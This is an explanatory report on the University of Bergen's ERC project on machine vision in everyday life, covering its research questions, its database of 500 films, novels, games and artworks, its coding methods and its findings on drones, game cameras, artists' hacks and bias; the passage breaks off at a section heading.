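# Machine Vision in Everyday Life: Jill Walker Rettberg's ERC project at the University of Bergen

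## What did the project set out to learn, and who carried it out?

Machine Vision in Everyday Life was a humanities research project at the University of Bergen in Norway. Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture there, led it from August 2018 to July 2024 with a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. She and her team wanted to know how technologies such as facial recognition, image filters, drones and image generators affect the way ordinary people understand themselves and the world. They interpreted 500 films, novels, games and artworks, recorded them in a public database, and studied how people use, sell and respond to the technologies.

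### What counts as machine vision

Most people encounter machine vision many times a day without calling it that. Phones read fingerprints before they unlock, apps scan barcodes and tag holiday photos, and Snapchat filters rely on software that locates the eyes and mouth. The University of Bergen's *Your digital life* used examples like these, along with surveillance, social control and warfare, to introduce an exhibition that the project opened in 2021.

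In *Machine Vision*, the book she wrote out of the project, Rettberg (2023) defines machine vision as "the registration, analysis and representation of visual information by machines and algorithms". A sensor registers light, or some other signal such as infrared, and stores it as data. Software analyses the data, for instance by comparing a face at a passport gate with the photo on file. Then a device represents the result, often as a picture on a screen. Rettberg points out that the picture is optional. A self-driving car has to use its sensor data to respond to the road, but it can do that without showing anyone an image. Klingenberg (2021), in *machine vision*, recorded that the team's definition in February 2021 still had "generation" in place of "representation". "Representation" leaves more room for instruments that show things without making new images.

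Computer scientists usually call their field computer vision. Rettberg avoided that name because she wanted to include the history of seeing with instruments, much of which predates computers. Her book starts with a hand-held mirror of polished obsidian, about 8,000 years old, and continues through telescopes, photography and cinema. She includes this history because her argument is about social change. Linear perspective (the fifteenth-century technique for drawing depth on a flat surface) and the glass lenses in telescopes were, in her account, central to the scientific revolution, and photography and film also came with large changes in society. She needs these earlier cases for comparison when she asks whether AI will do something similar.

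This breadth is hard to reconcile with Rettberg's further statement that machine vision technologies store visual information as data that a computer can process, since obsidian mirrors and the first telescopes stored nothing. Gunderson, Solberg and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *Machine vision situations*, the team's main paper on method. They trace machine vision back to the camera and write only that its history can "arguably" include glasses, binoculars and microscopes.

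In practice the team defined machine vision broadly. *Representations of machine vision technologies in artworks, games and narratives* (Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues, 2022) lists the 26 technologies that could qualify a work for the database. They include ordinary cameras as well as facial recognition, drones and deepfakes (videos in which machine learning imitates a specific person). Microscopes and telescopes share an entry, which can also include a rifle scope if its zoom is strong enough. A general claim about how fiction treats "machine vision" may therefore combine technologies as different as telescopes and killer drones, so results for a single technology are usually easier to interpret.

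### From selfies to a grant application

The University of Bergen's *€2 million to study the cultural effects of machine vision* traced the idea to Rettberg's earlier work on selfies, the subject of her 2014 book *Seeing Ourselves Through Technology*. She had noticed that machines process selfies as well as people looking at them. The phone encodes the image, a filter alters it and facial recognition software analyses it. People now hold a camera up to their face, as they would for a selfie, to unlock a phone or get money from a bank account. A company may also photograph someone's face to guess their mood, perhaps to sell them something.

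Rettberg claimed on this basis that the spread of machine vision is as important as the arrival of print or linear perspective, and that society will change as much as it did then. No six-year study could confirm that forecast. Her application also rested on a more modest claim, that there was a gap in the research.

In the project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of EU-funded research, Rettberg wrote that computer scientists were working extensively on machine vision. Scholars of culture mostly studied whole systems, such as surveillance, or professional uses, such as scientific imaging. Film studies and neighbouring fields had valuable theories of the image, but these mostly concerned twentieth-century media. Work on current technologies was fragmented and lacked a unifying theory. She found that ordinary people with phones were missing from the research.

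The gap was real, though others had worked on related subjects. Rettberg credits Kelly Gates with an early book on facial recognition and other biometrics, from 2011, and Simone Browne with showing how slavery and surveillance are interlinked. Both books fit her description of research on systems, so they support her claim more than they refute it. Gates later sat on the project's advisory board.

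The goals in the application were to develop "a cohesive theory of everyday machine vision" and to influence engineers in ways that would help them design technologies that are "ethical, just and democratic". This was ambitious for a team of five. In its closing report to the EU, CORDIS's *Machine Vision in Everyday Life*, the team says it developed a theory of how everyday machine vision affects people, but it names methods as its most important innovations.

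### The three research questions

Rettberg, Gunderson and colleagues, in *Machine Vision in Everyday Life*, their illustrated final report of 2024, give the questions in full.

The first question is which kinds of agency develop, and which shrink, when individual people use machine vision. Agency ordinarily means a person's capacity to act, but the team used the word more broadly. Gunderson and colleagues adopted a test from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, under which a thing has agency if it makes a difference to what another agent does, whether or not it intends anything. A surveillance camera has agency in this sense if a burglar sees it and walks away.

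Their own examples are harder. When the police arrest the wrong person because a facial recognition algorithm misidentified them, are the police, the algorithm or its programmers responsible? When somebody types a prompt into an image generator, who made the picture? The team starts from distributed agency, the view that people, technologies and institutions share the power to make things happen. On this view, one party can gain agency without another losing it, and the shares need not be equal. This is a good way to describe how a wrongful arrest came about, but it helps less with blame, since an algorithm can affect an outcome without being able to answer for it.

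The second question is whether people who manipulate images as data every day come to see the world, and themselves, as malleable. Somebody who smooths her skin with a filter each morning might start to see her actual face as something to edit, or she might just treat the filter as a joke. This is probably the hardest of the three questions because it concerns cause and effect in people's minds. Strong evidence would require following the same people over time, or comparing heavy users with people who rarely use filters.

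The third concerns the values machine vision carries and the biases it introduces or supports. Rettberg gives two familiar examples. Facial recognition systems are often better at identifying white men than Black women, and models trained on captioned pictures from the internet tend to depict nurses as women and doctors as men. The team could build on a good deal of earlier work on bias, but how artists, storytellers and users interpret such biases was still an open question.

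### Creative works and ethnography

The team investigated all three questions in two ways. One was to study creative works that show machine vision, such as a film about police drones, or use it, such as an installation that runs facial recognition on museum visitors.

Gunderson and colleagues give several reasons for using science fiction to study everyday life. Fiction and games let a society respond to a technology in ways that rational debate does not always express. Many technologies appeared in myths or science fiction before anyone built them, and people become familiar with devices on screen before they can get them. Rettberg puts more weight on emotion. In an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about near-future technology, a mother has an implant put into her child that lets her see what the child sees and block out anything upsetting. Unlike a patent application, the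 episode makes viewers who sympathise with her think about what they would do in her place.

The obvious worry is that a film is evidence of what its makers imagined. It does not show what anyone does with a phone.

The other line of work, ethnography, partly addresses that worry. Ethnographers spend time among the people they study, taking part, watching and interviewing. They usually study a few settings in depth and don't seek a representative sample. Rettberg and colleagues worked in Taipei, Hong Kong and Chicago and in online communities. They describe the purpose as triangulation, which here means comparing their analyses of creative works with the everyday use of the technologies. Under the original plan, the ethnographer would study the developers of consumer apps as well as the users.

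The team combined close reading with distant reading to study the creative works. In close reading, the traditional method of literary studies, a scholar interprets one work in detail, paying attention to its wording, its images and anything that does not quite fit. In distant reading, a scholar uses data to look for patterns across many works, for example by counting what drones do in hundreds of stories. In *How art, games and stories can help us develop ethical machine vision*, Meyer announced a seminar where Rettberg would explain how distant reading and network analysis (mapping which items occur together) can give "a big picture of cultural discourse".

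A broad overview requires first reducing each novel to a few labels. Rettberg and colleagues call data visualisation an act of interpretation that reduces its material, so they wanted close readings alongside it. To support both, they built the database around what they called the machine vision situation, a moment in a work when the technology makes a difference to what happens.

### Money, dates and people

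The ERC funded the project through a Consolidator Grant, a type for mid-career researchers who are building up a team (grant agreement 771800). *Machine Vision*, a data sheet copied from the EU's open data, lists the grant as 1,999,547 euros, the project's entire planned cost. The Norwegian Research Council later added funds for the exhibition and for a series of larps, live action roleplaying games in which participants act out characters in an invented setting.

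The project was planned to run for five years, from 1 August 2018 to 31 July 2023, but it ran until 31 July 2024. The project page, University of Bergen's *Machine Vision*, still lists the 2023 end date, while the University of Bergen list of ERC grants has 2024. Rettberg and colleagues give no reason for the extra year in their final report. The pandemic seems the likely cause, since they mention that it forced them to cancel workshops and meet online, but they do not link it to the extra year. Late hiring seems an unlikely cause. The university had announced that the doctoral researchers would start in January 2020, but all three were already at a project workshop in April 2019.

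Rettberg was the principal investigator and also did fieldwork on neighbourhood surveillance in a suburb of Chicago. The three doctoral researchers divided the creative works among themselves. Ragnhild Solberg, who had trained as a high school teacher, covered games. Linda Kronman, a media artist from Finland, covered digital art. She belongs to the artist collective KairUs, and the team disclosed a possible conflict of interest because three of the collective's works are in the database. Marianne Gunderson, who came from gender studies, covered narratives and social media. All three finished their doctorates, Gunderson last, in November 2024.

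Gabriele de Seta, a sociologist, joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher in early 2020. He had earned his doctorate in Hong Kong and then worked in Taipei. His ethnography focused on machine vision in Chinese everyday life.

Stein Magne Bjørklund developed the database. Research assistants Linn Heidi Stokkedal and Kurdin Jacob helped gather and curate the data and run the project. The team also hired ten students to look for more films and novels. Half of the students were immigrants to Norway, so the search could cover more languages and cultures.

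The team describes the project as a launch pad, and it did lead to larger grants. CORDIS lists three:

- The Center for Digital Narrative at Bergen, with Rettberg as co-director, has about 15 million euros for the ten years to 2033.
- AI STORIES is Rettberg's second ERC project, worth 2.5 million euros and due to run until 2029. It tests whether narrative patterns deep in the training data of generative AI bias the stories that come out.
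- ALGOFOLK is de Seta's project on "algorithmic folklore", the ways in which automation and everyday creativity shape each other. It has about 2 million euros from the Trond Mohn Research Foundation and the university, and runs until 2028.

On those timetables, all three are still under way at the end of 2026. Team members have also sat on expert committees for the Norwegian government and the Norwegian Research Council. Rettberg recalls in CORDIS's *Seeing machine vision as more than a technology* that the group quickly became "a go-to source for information" once generative AI went mainstream, though she does not name a law or guideline that came out of the advice.

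## How were 500 films, novels, games and artworks turned into data?

To look for patterns across hundreds of creative works, the team had to describe horror stories and museum installations in the same terms. A researcher interpreted each work and entered labels for it in the database by hand. Rettberg and colleagues describe the procedure in the accompanying data paper.

### Finding the works

The team collected works from January 2019 until September or October 2021 (the data paper gives both end dates). A work qualified if it was a video game, an artwork or a narrative, used or showed at least one of the 26 technologies, and had machine vision as one of its themes.

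The team defined technologies by how creative works portray them, so an engineer might classify some of them differently. Fingerprint scanning, for example, counts as biometrics but not as object recognition, although the team acknowledges that the two are technically similar. The team used the label "AI" only for general-purpose systems, which excludes programs that can only recognise faces or play a game.

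The researchers searched the game store Steam, the film database IMDb, Google Books and several archives of digital art for the names of technologies. They followed the automatic recommendations on Steam and Goodreads, went through festival programmes and award shortlists, and looked for more works by people they had already found. They call this strategic sampling. They aimed to include both popular and odd works, and to stop at saturation, when further examples added nothing new. They reached that point quickly for image generation with neural networks. They took at most three works from any one artist, because some artists use machine vision in everything they make.

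The dataset contains 77 games, 190 artworks and 233 narratives. Four-fifths of the works date from 2011 to 2021, and only 34 are from before 2000, the oldest from 1891. Some entries cover a whole series, so all of *Black Mirror* counts as one work, as do the *Hunger Games* novels together with their film adaptations.

This is a sensible way to find variety, but it rules out some kinds of statistics. The number of image-generation works in the database partly reflects when the researchers stopped looking, so it is a poor estimate of how many such works exist. Fan fiction is scarce in the database because its writers rarely mention machine vision in titles, tags or blurbs, which made it hard to find by searching. Rettberg and colleagues write that they wanted a broad range of examples, not a complete collection.

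### Works, situations and characters

The dataset has three main tables. The table of works records each work's year, country, topics and technologies, with separate columns for technologies the work shows and those it uses. The researchers also gave each work one or more sentiments from a fixed list of 20. For example, they gave the film *Minority Report* "hostile", "intrusive" and "oppressive", and the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* "alien", "helpful" and "intimate".

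A second table lists the species, gender, race or ethnicity, age and sexuality of 778 characters who interact with machine vision. Where a work did not state these traits, the coders inferred them from cultural cues if they could and otherwise entered "Unknown". They also used "Unknown" for mixed groups, so a count of unknowns includes both cases. The Gamemasters in *The Hunger Games*, for example, visibly include men and women, so their gender is entered as "Unknown".

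The third table holds the machine vision situations. The data paper counts 874 of them, but *A Dataset Documenting Representations of Machine Vision Technologies in Artworks* (Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues, 2022), the description in the data repository, gives 884. That description also gives two different genre breakdowns of the 500 works, which add up to 504 and 506. The repository has reached version 2.3, so somebody may have added entries, but the description does not explain the difference. The better figure is 874, because *What Machine Vision Does* (Rettberg, Gunderson and colleagues, 2024), the final report, still uses it, and the genre counts that go with it add up to 500.

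### Why the team switched to verbs

In the team's first model of a situation, coders described the "operators" of the technology and the people "watched" through it in each work. This suits a guard looking at a security monitor, but it fits badly when a drone acts without a pilot or when people point a camera at themselves. Rettberg and colleagues came to think that the model had a built-in assumption that a human always operates machine vision as a tool for watching another human. Because the project was studying who has agency, the team needed a form that left this open.

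Solberg and Gunderson came up with the replacement, in which coders listed every participant in the situation and gave each one verbs. Participants could be characters, technologies or entities. The entities were ten generic agents, such as "Corporation", "Government", "Image" and "User". Verbs ending in *-ing* described what a participant did, and verbs ending in *-ed* described what happened to it. Coders could choose any verb that fitted the sentence "This technology is ___ing" or "This technology is ___ed", and they could give one participant several verbs, even contradictory ones.

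Gunderson and colleagues say they had "naively" expected technologies mostly to see, represent and record. They soon found that the technologies also decided, tricked and killed.

The verbs put the theory of distributed agency into a form that a database can store. Latour's test of whether a thing makes a difference justifies giving a camera a verb. The political theorist Jane Bennett describes the assemblage, a loose grouping of people and things in which no single member controls the outcome. This is why the database lists all the participants side by side and records how each is affected. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Her definition doesn't require consciousness, so a coder can write that a machine is "interpreting" without claiming that it has a mind.

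The database entry for *Mosaic Virus*, an artwork by Anna Ridler, shows how this works for real machines. Ridler photographed and labelled 10,000 tulips and trained an image generator on them. The coders described her as classifying, labelling, selecting and speculating, and the software as learning, generating, hallucinating and co-creating. The entry credits both for the pictures, but it does not record that long stretches of human work alternated with short bursts in which the software ran by itself. Gunderson and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

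The team also compromised on games, leaving players out of the data unless they interact with machine vision directly, as in *Pokémon Go*, so that games would be comparable with novels and films. In *Detroit: Become Human*, for example, the player controls Connor, an android detective, who can hack a surveillance camera in a lift and kill two guards. The entry records Connor as hacking, the camera as hacked and the corporation that owns it as "blinded", but omits the player. Leaving players out is reasonable for a study of what works depict, but it makes the data of little use for studying the agency of people who play.

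### The killing in "Drones Don't Kill People"

Gunderson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a short story by Annalee Newitz, narrated by a surveillance drone. A corporation working for the Turkish government uses a group of largely autonomous drones to watch a professor and his family. One night the drones record the mother answering a question from her daughter, and they debate whether to report it. On the strength of that recording, the family is identified as dissidents, and the drones receive an order to assassinate them. The database entry for the killing contains these verbs:

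| Participant | What it does | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation | subcontracting, employing, deciding, ordering | |
| Drones | obeying, deciding, killing, watching, recording | |
| Professor, his wife and his son | | killed |
| Professor's daughter | evading, watching, screaming | killed, recorded |

"Ordering" and "obeying" show that the corporation has power over the drones, but "deciding" appears in both rows, so the coders did not treat the drones as mere weapons. Three members of the family have no active verbs because they die before they can respond. The daughter survives the first shot long enough to evade, watch and scream. "Recorded" matters a great deal because her screams stay in the drones' shared memory and affect them for the rest of the story.

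The table also has no column for the object of an action, so it doesn't show what the corporation decided and what the drones decided. This is what a reader would most like to know when considering who is responsible. Because these drones are sentient, the coders treated them as characters, so a researcher who counts only the verbs in the technology column could miss some of the deadliest drones in the collection.

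When Gunderson and colleagues reread the story for their article, they noticed a situation they had missed when entering the data. The drones, now working for another government, are guarding an empty desert road and have nothing to do. They browse the web, find pictures of drones with painted faces, and start to wonder what they are themselves. The new entry describes the drones as "bored", "recognising" and "changing", and the images as "fascinating". Gunderson and colleagues call this situation the story's true turning point because it leads the drones to form a political movement for AI rights.

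They offer the omission as an example of how interpretation develops, and they deserve credit for publishing it. If specialists can miss the turning point of a short story, they have probably also missed scenes in long novels and in games with branching plots. The 874 situations average fewer than two per work, and the data paper describes them as selective, so they are best understood as moments that caught a coder's attention.

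### How to count without counting twice

The published file of works is easy to misread in a spreadsheet because it has a separate row for every unique combination of values. *Minority Report* has three sentiments and, in the data paper's simplified example, three technologies (augmented reality, biometrics and facial recognition). The film therefore takes up nine rows, and facial recognition appears in three of them.

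The full file also includes topics, characters and situations, which multiply the number of rows. *Minority Report* has 442 rows, 72 of which mention facial recognition. *Black Mirror* has 26,880, while *Vibe Check*, an artwork that uses emotion recognition and has a single sentiment, has one. A simple count of rows would give *Black Mirror* about 61 times the weight of *Minority Report*.

Rettberg and colleagues warn about this and recommend selecting only the columns needed for the question, always including the work's identification number, and then deleting duplicate rows. If the technology column is selected, each work then counts once for each technology. Without the identification number, the software would merge different works that share the same values.

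Even without duplicates, the file does not record which technology a sentiment refers to. The coders assigned sentiments to a work as a whole, and the file pairs each one with every technology in that work. *Minority Report* has a "hostile" row for biometrics because the film has that label, whether or not a coder thought the biometrics in particular were hostile. A comparison of attitudes to different technologies therefore shows which labels and technologies tend to appear in the same works. If a game has only one technology, the sentiments for the game and the technology are the same, but in a series like *Black Mirror* they can be very different.

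### Algorithmic failure

Rettberg wrote on her blog that looking at the most common uses of machine vision was "a bit boring", since people obviously use it to scan and analyse things. She wanted to find the unusual cases among hundreds of situations, and she found a way to do this in anthropology.

Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022), in *The Thick Machine*, trained a neural network on 175,000 Facebook comments to guess which emoji reaction went with each comment. The network and people who played the same game did equally badly, guessing correctly 51% of the time, and they failed in roughly the same ways. Easy cases tended to be unambiguous, but a laughing face may express amusement, sarcasm or desperation. An ethnographer would want to look more closely at comments whose meaning is unclear, so the researchers used the network's failures to find them.

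Rettberg tried the idea on the machine vision data with a much simpler model and described the results in *Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology* (2022). She used the k-nearest-neighbours algorithm, which classifies a new case by the majority answer among the most similar known cases. The model predicted whether an action was active (a verb ending in *-ing*) or passive (*-ed*), using only information about the fictional characters. Rettberg published the code in *Scripts for Testing Algorithmic Failure*, and it needs only the tables of characters and situations.

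The actions that the model predicted correctly were generally unemotional, with characters using machine vision as a simple tool. Those it got wrong were more ambivalent and emotional, and involved more complicated power relations between characters and technologies. Rettberg concluded that the method works outside anthropology and does not need a neural network.

A wrong guess means that an action departs from the pattern the model found among characters with similar traits. The cause may be an interesting story, a rare type of character, traits marked "Unknown", or a coder's mistake. Traits determine little about a character's actions; the daughter in Newitz's story, for example, is both watching and killed. Using different traits or a different number of neighbours could also change which guesses are wrong. Only close reading can separate the interesting cases from the accidents, so Rettberg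 proposes the method as a way of choosing what to read.

Munk and colleagues could check this because people also struggled with the comments the network got wrong, which makes it more likely that the comments themselves were ambiguous. It is harder to draw the same conclusion about actions from a model that uses a character's age and gender but has no information about the plot. A stronger test would be to have readers rate the ambiguity of both correctly and incorrectly predicted actions, without telling them which were which.

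In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) object that humanities scholars often take a single wrong answer from a chatbot as proof of what is wrong with generative AI. They argue that such systems are probabilistic, so the next answer may be different. Rettberg mostly avoids this problem because she uses a model's errors to learn about stories, not to make claims about AI. But their more general point, that even the best anecdote is only a sample, applies to any conclusions she or others draw from the cases the model picks out.

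The method can also miss stereotypes, which matters for the project's question about bias. If stories routinely show one group of people being watched and scanned, a model would learn the pattern and guess correctly, and the stereotype would be among the predictable cases that nobody reads closely. Finding such patterns requires ordinary counting. Rettberg asks for more research into which data and which kinds of machine learning suit the method, but the final report calls it "an effective strategy", which is a lot to conclude from one trial on this dataset.

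### How far to trust the sample and the labels

The works come from 59 countries, but 78.6% are from North America and Europe. Rettberg and colleagues point out that the country labels are imprecise, because an artist from another part of the world who lives in Berlin may count as German. The skew is strongest among narratives, where English-language films, novels and series dominate. To reduce it, students searched for films and novels from elsewhere, and Rettberg and colleagues hired Graziele Lautenschlaeger, a Brazilian media artist and researcher, who identified 20 works from Latin America. These efforts widened the range of examples but did not make the collection representative, so its percentages can't be generalized to world culture.

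The team readily acknowledges that the labels are interpretations. Deciding that a film presents surveillance as "creepy" is a judgement, and Gunderson and colleagues argue that designing the database was one too. This is fair, and far better than presenting the labels as measurements. But some interpretations are more stable than others, and another trained reader might not have chosen the same label.

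Rettberg and colleagues say that they tagged many works as a group until they agreed on most of the tagging, then worked individually and met again when someone had low confidence in an entry. They call this intercoder reliability, but they report no coefficient for it, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. A coefficient would be awkward for the verbs, since one coder might choose "watching" where another chose "observing", but it would have been quite feasible for the 20 sentiments. Because the later meetings depended on someone having low confidence, they would not have revealed cases where two coders would have confidently chosen different labels.

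A different doctoral researcher covered each genre, so if art looks more critical of machine vision than games do, some of the difference could come from the coders. The shared training and the core team's checks on the students' entries make a large effect less likely, but no one can estimate its size without double coding. The team has published the list of works and its written descriptions of the situations, so other researchers could still recode a sample to measure the effect.

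The second version of Gunderson and colleagues' article on situations, published in March 2024, received three approvals in open peer review. In the first version, seven months earlier, they had called the situation a "method-agnostic" unit of analysis, which they changed to the more modest "flexible". The approvals are a good sign for the model as a way of thinking about agency, but they don't show how consistently the team applied it to 500 works.

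Data collection stopped just before text-to-image generators reached the general public in 2022. The database does include image generation, but mostly from a period when it took the sort of effort Ridler put into her tulips. Typing a sentence into Midjourney divides the work between person and machine differently. Gunderson and colleagues discuss such generators in their article and argue that their model can handle any interaction in which people and technologies share agency in new ways. That seems right, but the 874 situations still record how people imagined machine vision up to 2021.

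## What did the creative works show about machine vision?

Across the 500 works, coders assigned the sentiment "helpful" most often. The exception was art, which Rettberg and colleagues found most often presented machine vision as flawed and only rarely as helpful.

The most common label may apply to a minority of works, since there were 20 to choose from. The overall result also depends on how many works of each kind the team collected. Games and narratives together outnumber artworks, and "flawed" might have been the most common label in a collection with more art. The difference between genres is more informative, and it makes sense because a player needs night vision goggles to work, whereas artists often choose a system to expose its faults.

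Attitudes also vary by technology. Works that feature drones, facial recognition or surveillance cameras tend to portray machine vision as hostile. It tends to appear helpful in works with holograms, augmented reality (digital images laid over the user's view of the world), general AI or devices that show what the eye can't see, such as night vision. Because the sentiments describe whole works, these differences partly reflect the kinds of stories in which each technology appears.

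None of this measures public opinion. Someone who loves films about killer drones may also fly one at weekends.

### Who looks at whom

Rettberg and colleagues conclude that machine vision is "often a male gaze" and that men are targets of hostility. In film theory, the male gaze means camerawork that presents women as a heterosexual man might look at them.

A claim like this needs proportions as well as totals, because a collection with more male characters will have more men doing almost everything. Other researchers can calculate the proportions with the code in Rettberg's *Scripts for analysing data from "A Dataset Documenting Representations of Machine Vision"* (2022), which joins the characters' traits to their verbs.

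It is harder to tell whether the technology has anything to do with the pattern, because the project collected no comparison group of works without machine vision. *Boys dont cry or kiss or dance*, a computational study of 912 scripts from films in general, with about 20,000 characters, found that male characters had more agency and that women were more often the ones being looked at. The pattern in stories about machine vision may simply carry over from films like these.

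### Who controls the drone?

Rettberg (2022), in *Controlling Drones in Contemporary Science Fiction*, took a closer look at the 79 situations that involve drones. She presented the study at a conference in Sheffield, and a book chapter followed in 2024. In the conference version she counted 259 actions and compared them with those of machine vision technologies as a whole. These are some of the most frequent, starting with those most typical of drones:

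| Action | Share of drones' actions | Share of all technologies' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Targeting | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Controlled | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Recording | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Scanning | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Revealing | 2.7% | 4.4% |

Killing makes up 4.2% of what drones do, about five times its share for machine vision in general. The counts are small, though, with only 11 killings among 259 drone actions and seven instances of "controlled". The table probably also leaves out sentient drones like those in Newitz's story.

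Rettberg thinks the scenes are more complicated than the verbs, which taken alone suggest that drones are tools under human control. In the Norwegian series *Beforeigners* (2019), a naked man called Navn is hunting a rabbit with a stone when the picture switches to a green-tinged view from above, with a cross-hatch marking his body. He looks up at the camera, and bullets hit him. Rettberg argues that seeing the murder from the weapon's position makes viewers complicit, even though they can only watch and don't pull the trigger as they would in a game.

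Other works show people struggling for control or losing it. In Cory Doctorow's *Little Brother* and Tim Maughan's *Infinite Detail*, protesters fly their own drones against police drones. The narrator of Yudhanjaya Wijeratne's novel *The Salvage Crew* is a ship's AI that explores a planet with drones and robotic spiders. The AI spends a few minutes attacking the shadows of two trees because its image recognition overfits, meaning it has learned its training examples too closely and misreads new scenes.

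According to the final report's summary of the finished chapter, Rettberg argues that the control of drones recurs in stories as a way of negotiating with a technology they generally present as oppressive. When protesters in a novel take on a police drone, for instance, readers can imagine having some power over surveillance. This is plausible, but thrillers also need conflict, and writers may include a struggle for the controls simply because it is exciting. Counting verbs can't decide between these explanations, but interviews with writers and readers could help.

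### Seeing through the camera in games

Games let players use machine vision technology themselves. In *Watch Dogs: Legion* (2020), the player's character hacks into London's surveillance network with a laptop. According to the project's database entry, the player can take over a camera and see through it, or take control of police drones and ground vehicles. Only the surveillance cameras give the player a machine's point of view, since the game shows its drones from the outside.

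In *(Always) Playing the Camera* (2022), Ragnhild Solberg used this game and *Final Fantasy VII Remake*, drawing on a set of 41 games with surveillance cameras, to develop the idea of "cyborg vision", a combination of human and machine perspectives. When the player takes over a camera in London, the player's screen shows the camera's image. The player is now looking with human eyes through a lens fixed to a wall, while the character who hacked the camera is somewhere else.

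She took the cyborg from Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar who argued that everyone sees from a particular position. Each camera in the game has a position and a limited view, and the player has to move from one to another to work out what is going on. This differs from the common image of surveillance as an all-seeing eye without a body. Solberg also found that a game can criticise surveillance while letting players enjoy the power it gives them.

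Cyborg vision is a very broad concept. Almost every three-dimensional game shows its world through a virtual camera, so nearly all players have cyborg vision in some sense. The surveillance camera is useful to Solberg because it makes it obvious that players are seeing through a camera.

*"Too Easy" or "Too Much"?* (Solberg, 2022) examines games that promise the player superhuman power. In one mission in the war game *Call of Duty 4* (2007), soldiers cut the electricity to a house and enter wearing night vision goggles. Their enemies can't see in the dark, and the captain remarks that the goggles make it "too easy".

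In another mission, the player fires from a gunship at people who appear as white or black shapes on a thermal camera. Allies on the ground wear blinking infrared lights, so the player is supposed to shoot whatever doesn't blink. But the picture blurs and lags when the camera moves, which can make enemies seem to blink. The crew also keep misunderstanding which building or road the others mean. The player seems all-powerful but depends on an imperfect machine to tell friends from enemies. *Spec Ops: The Line*, a later game, has a similar mission and then makes the player face what the weapons did to the people below.

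The dependence is more obvious in *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020). The hero, V, investigates crimes with Braindance, a virtual reality system that replays other people's memories and emotions. It also captures sights and sounds the person recording never noticed. V finds the first session "too much" and struggles to separate the recording from reality. After a few more sessions, V masters the system and stops complaining. Solberg acknowledges that this is the familiar story of a human conquering a machine.

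Solberg concludes that the heroes' superhuman vision was never exclusively human. This is convincing for both games, though it is also largely true of anyone who wears glasses. The thermal camera is the best example because its faults can change whom the player shoots. Even in this case, she attributes the crew's confusion to human interpretation, so it is unclear how much of it counts as the machine's agency. She chose the two games because they emphasise the hero's power and hide the technology's contribution, so they can't show how common this is among the 77 games in the database.

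Solberg's doctoral thesis, *Playing posthumanism* (2023), combines these studies with one on holograms in 24 games. Posthumanism here means seeing people as entangled with machines and other beings rather than above them. She finds that machine vision in games always gives a partial view from a particular position, but that stories of domination in the games obscure this.

### From hijacked cameras to tricked AI

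Linda Kronman studied artists who hack machine vision and found 36 hacking-related works among the 190 artworks in the database, made between 2002 and 2020. Rettberg and colleagues summarise her main finding as a shift from hijacking surveillance camera signals in the early 2000s to tricking AI software. The early works dealt only with surveillance cameras. Around 2010, artists began to take on facial recognition and other software that interprets what a camera records.

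In 2008, the artist duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik ran workshops where people built devices to pick up surveillance camera signals, then walked around the city with them to watch the cameras' footage. Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* (2010) consists of make-up and hairstyles that stopped a widely used algorithm from detecting a face. Newer software has since made that algorithm obsolete, so the original designs no longer work.

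In Joy Buolamwini's video *The Coded Gaze* (2016), face-detection software fails to detect her face because she is a Black woman and its training images were disproportionately of white people. It detects her when she puts on a white mask. Paolo Cirio's *Capture* (2020) is about how the police use facial recognition. He collected photographs of police officers' faces as a speculative first step towards an app that would identify officers who were violent at protests. France's interior minister demanded that the work be removed, and an exhibition in Tourcoing dropped it. The publicity helped a petition against certain uses of facial recognition reach about 50,000 signatures.

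Better training data might fix the failure that Buolamwini exposed, but it would not address Cirio's objection, because a more accurate system would make it easier to identify people at a protest.

The works show a clear shift in what artists do, from working on wires and signals to trying to find out what a program will get wrong. This is partly because artists respond to the technology around them. Thirty-six works are too few to date the shift precisely, and Kronman says they are not representative.

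Kronman (2020) calls cameras equipped with such software "intuition machines". *Intuition Machines* argues that people have handed over some of their quick, unconscious judgement to machines in the hope of getting objective answers. Like a person with a hunch, a program that labels a picture "82% banana" gives an answer without reasons, and the answer depends on past examples, which people selected and labelled. Kronman concludes that these results can still be helpful as long as nobody blindly treats them as a signal to act immediately.

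The comparison is a good warning against treating a percentage as a fact. But it has limits, because researchers can test a program on thousands of images and measure how often it is wrong, and for whom, which is much harder to do with a person's hunches.

### Who introduces the bias?

*Suspicious Behavior* (2020), which Kronman made with Andreas Zingerle, imitates a training course for clickworkers, people who label images online for small payments. The visitor plays a new worker and labels surveillance images to teach a machine to spot suspicious behaviour. Such systems are supposed to replace racial profiling with a neutral analysis of what people do. Kronman objects that nobody has clear criteria for what counts as abnormal.

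Kronman also studied real labelling interfaces and workflows, and Rettberg and colleagues write that her research supports earlier findings that the people who curate the data have a great deal of power. People often blame biased datasets on the workers who label the images, but curators decide which categories those workers can use. A worker who can only choose between "suspicious" and "normal" has no way to say that the question makes no sense. The interface makes the curators' power hard to notice because it presents their categories as instructions to follow.

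The workers may still be biased. Kronman found that biases enter through repeated loops in which people and machines both interpret the images. The artwork is a good way to experience the problem, but it can't establish how much bias comes from each source, especially since Kronman and Zingerle were the curators who designed its tutorial. A better test would give several groups of workers the same images but different categories and instructions. If the labels varied more between the groups than within them, that would be strong evidence that the curators matter most.

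In their final report, Rettberg and colleagues call machine vision "biased at every level", citing Kronman's doctoral thesis, *Performing Bias* (2024). They count as bias the prejudices in historical data, the groups that datasets leave out or stereotype, and the labels, as well as the exploitation of workers and the use of people's data without consent. They note that machine learning specialists also use "bias" to mean something a model needs to make accurate predictions about new data. The team doubts that more diverse datasets would be enough to fix the harms, because these start long before anyone uses the software.

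Art can make these harms visible, but much of the best evidence for them comes from outside art. Buolamwini's mask shows one program failing on one face. She is also a computer scientist, and in *Gender Shades* (2018) she and Timnit Gebru tested gender classification products. The products were more accurate for lighter-skinned men and performed poorly on darker-skinned women, which shows that her experience was part of a pattern.

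### Augmented reality and Alexa

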